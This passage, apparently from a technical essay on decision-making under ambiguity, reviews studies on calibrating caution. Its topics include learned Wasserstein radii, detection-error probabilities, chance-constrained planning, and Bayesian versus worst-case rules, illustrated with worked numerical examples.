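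Because this method uses unseen data from the same source, it can detect errors due to small samples but not changes in the world. For example, if a delivery robot's designer compares radii on summer trips, the results don't show how much caution the robot needs on ice.

The radius can also vary with the situation. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains one neural network to predict stock returns and another to set the Wasserstein radius, so that decisions are more cautious when forecasts are less reliable. Over 515 test days with 20 American stocks, the learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius around the same forecasts. Guo concludes that learning the radius reduces unnecessary conservatism.

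The returns don't support the conclusion that the fixed radius was needlessly cautious. If it had been, we would expect the portfolio with the smaller, learned radius to earn more, but it earned 26.3% a year and the one with the fixed radius earned 27.5%, at almost the same volatility. Another portfolio, with a radius of 7.9 around historical returns, earned only 4.6%, so a smaller radius around a different nominal model is little evidence of less caution. The units of the radius are also unclear. In Guo's formula, a radius of 24 would outweigh any realistic daily return and force nearly equal holdings. The portfolio evidently didn't have nearly equal holdings, so the experiment apparently rescales the radius.

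Guo's evidence that some caution helps is stronger. A portfolio chosen as if the forecasts were exact lost 25.2% a year. When Guo removed the part of the training that matches the radius to past forecast errors, the radius fell to 1 and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year. The full method's radius was supposed to cover 90% of forecast errors but covered only 75.5%, because the training also rewarded small radii and good returns.

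### Detection-error probability

The economists Evan Anderson, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a check on whether a worst-case model is still credible given the data. The detection-error probability is the chance that a statistical test would confuse the worst-case model with the nominal one. A tester can calculate it as follows:

1. Find the worst-case model for the action in question.
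2. Simulate as many observations as the agent has, using the nominal model. Record how often they are more likely under the worst-case model.
3. Simulate the same number from the worst-case model, and record how often they are more likely under the nominal one.
4. Average the two error rates.

The result is 0.5 if the data can't distinguish the models at all, and approaches zero as they become easy to tell apart.

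The calculation doesn't need simulation when the success probability is 0.5 under the nominal model and 0.3 under the worst-case model. With 20 trials, eight or more successes favour 0.5 and seven or fewer favour 0.3. The nominal model produces seven or fewer 13.2% of the time, and the worst-case model produces eight or more 22.8% of the time, so the average error rate is 0.18. The next table shows how this average falls with more data, alongside the 95% interval if half the trials succeed.

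| Trials | Detection-error probability, 0.5 against 0.3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

A designer who wants a detection-error probability of at least 0.1 can plan for a worst-case model of 0.3 after 20 trials but not after 50. To keep the detection-error probability at about 0.18, the designer has to halve the worst-case model's distance from 0.5 each time the data quadruple, so the worst-case model moves from 0.3 after 20 trials to 0.4 after 80.

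The check can distinguish between agents that value an action equally. In an earlier example, a maxmin agent with the range 0.3 to 0.7 and an agent with a KL penalty both valued the ambiguous action at 30, but the penalty agent's worst-case model had a success probability of only 0.14. After 20 trials, the detection-error probability for that model is about 0.04. By this standard, the penalty agent is preparing for a much less credible scenario than the maxmin agent is.

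The threshold is still a matter of judgement. A high detection-error probability means only that the data can't rule a model out, so a far-fetched model easily meets the threshold when data are scarce.

### More protection than the designer asked for

When designers state how often a plan may fail, excess caution can be tested directly. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) requires the estimated probability of exceeding a budget to be at most ε. A robust version guards against every distribution whose cumulative probabilities differ from the estimated ones by at most r. The paper proves that this is the same as lowering the limit to ε − r. If ε is 0.10 and r is 0.04, the planner accepts only plans with an estimated overrun probability of at most 6%. A planner that trusts its estimates but has a 6% limit accepts the same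 plans, so the accepted plans don't show whether a planner doubts its estimates or is stricter about known risks.

A plan's actual failure rate can be far below the one the designer allowed. In *Decision-Weighted Limit Theorems*, Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues (2026) examine a knapsack problem, in which a planner picks items to maximize value while keeping their uncertain combined weight within a capacity. An older method limits how far each item's weight, and the total weight of all the items, can stray from their averages. But that total includes items the planner doesn't pick, so in the worst case every chosen item can still be heavy, offset in the total by light items that weren't chosen.

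Suppose a planner picks two of three items. Each item's weight can be off by at most 1, and the total weight of all three can be off by at most 1.73. Both chosen items can be 1 too heavy if the third is 1 too light, so the planner must leave room for an extra 2. Bertsimas and colleagues apply the statistical limit on the total only to the chosen items, which reduces the allowance to 1.41.

Across 16,000 problems with a 5% limit on the chance of exceeding the capacity, the new method raised the value of the chosen items by 20.9% on average. Its average failure rate was between 3.45% and 4.95%, depending on the distribution of the weights, while the old method's was at most 0.10%. Most of the old method's caution was therefore unnecessary by the designer's own standard. However, the new method relies on a normal approximation, and with skewed weights its average failure rate exceeded 5% in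 10 of 16 settings, reaching 6.00% in one.

### Mixing trust and caution

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, note that researchers have no agreed way to quantify conservatism. Some use the size of the ambiguity set, and others use the value of the best decision under the robust model. Their own model gives weight θ to the worst case and 1 − θ to the distribution in the data. Ellsberg's rule similarly combined the worst case with the agent's best estimate.

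They prove that the first increases in θ have the largest effect on the value of the best decision. In the running example, the ambiguous action is worth 50 − 20θ and the alternative is a sure 40. As θ rises from 0 to 0.5, the value of the better option falls from 50 to 40, then stays there because the agent takes the sure amount. Setting θ = 0.5 therefore already produces all the possible caution in this example, though a developer might expect it to produce half.

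Tsang and Shehadeh tested the model on a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. With only 10 past observations, a shop that trusts the data overestimates its profit on average. A small θ reduced this bias with all four ambiguity sets they tried, but with three of the sets the bias was smaller than at θ = 0 only for θ up to 0.09. One of the three was a Wasserstein set with a radius of 100 units when average demand was 50, which is usually wide enough to include the possibility of zero demand. The low limit on θ is therefore partly due to the width of this set.

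Whether a larger θ raised or lowered the shop's order also depended on the set. With 100 observations, the order rose under a set that fixed the mean and variance of demand and fell under two of the others, so an observer couldn't tell from the order size alone whether the shop was cautious. Tsang and Shehadeh also report that intermediate values of θ can do better on new data than either extreme.

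### Prudence or error?

One reason to use a larger set is that optimisation magnifies mistakes. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* cites Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's observation from 2000 that a plan can cost far more than predicted even when the model is only slightly wrong. The optimizer's curse also makes even neutral agents overestimate their returns.

Supporters of a single prior can reply that this is a reason not to trust one estimate, and that an agent can average over many models without planning for the worst. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) provides some evidence for this by simulating a central bank that chooses a path for interest rates. It compares a rule that treats the bank's estimates as exact with a Bayes rule that averages over the uncertainty in them. The Bayes rule had a lower expected loss for 95.1% to 99.9% of the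 parameter values tested. The rule that treats estimates as exact had a median regret almost eight times as high when the bank surprised the public each quarter, and three times as high when it announced its path in advance. These results show that averaging avoids much of the damage from overconfidence, but they don't show that it beats worst-case planning, because the comparison doesn't include a maxmin rule.

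Averaging also covers only the models that the prior includes. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) therefore distinguishes doubt about a model's parameters from doubt about the model that links those parameters to outcomes. Each has its own ambiguity set, and for small sets the worst-case cost is roughly the expected cost plus a penalty for sensitivity to each kind of error. A designer can guard against a wrong model without exaggerating the doubt about its parameters. But a larger set helps only if it contains the missing possibility, and KL sets exclude any failure to which the nominal model assigns zero probability.

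Kitagawa and Martinalli also describe a compromise for cases where several accounts of how the economy works can fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind wouldn't separate them. They consider rules that use the worst case or the largest regret for this part of the uncertainty, and average over the part that the data can resolve. This division seems sensible, because the detection-error probability for accounts that fit equally well stays at 0.5 however much data arrives.

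Critics of worst-case rules also question where the worst case should stop. An agent that assumes the least favourable success probability could equally assume the least favourable outcome, as robust optimisation does. Choosing the edge of the set of probabilities is a judgement, just as choosing a prior is. In a single choice, a worst-case rule and a prior can lead to the same decision, since a risk-neutral agent that puts the chance of success below 0.4 also takes a sure 40 over a bet that pays 100. But no single probability can justify taking the sure 40 over both a bet on success and a bet on failure, as with Ellsberg's urns. Defenders can answer that the agent doesn't know which bet is better, and often can't bet on failure anyway.

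How much caution makes sense also depends on whether errors are shared across tasks. Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks, each offering the ambiguous action or a sure 40, and each success probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Always taking the ambiguous action earns 5,000 on average, while always taking the sure amount earns 4,000. If the probabilities are independent, an agent that always takes the ambiguous action has only about a 2% chance of earning less than 4,000. If a single probability applies to all the tasks, that chance is about 49%. A Bayesian who dislikes low totals can therefore be cautious about shared errors through ordinary risk aversion. The maxmin agent is more cautious still, because it doesn't trust that 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely.

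The shared case is less alarming if the agent can learn. Twenty attempts can distinguish a probability of 0.3 from one of 0.7 with an error rate of about 3%. If the probability is 0.3, the agent earns on average 200 less from those attempts than from the sure amounts. If it is 0.7, the agent earns on average 600 more and can expect to gain another 2,400 on the remaining 80 tasks. An agent that refuses even to try gives up a large potential gain to avoid a much smaller expected loss.

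This argument fails if one bad attempt ends the run or does lasting harm, because the agent then risks much more to get the information. Even then, the size of the harm should be counted in the payoffs, where it lowers the action's value whether or not the odds are known. Only uncertainty about the probability of the harm justifies a larger ambiguity set.
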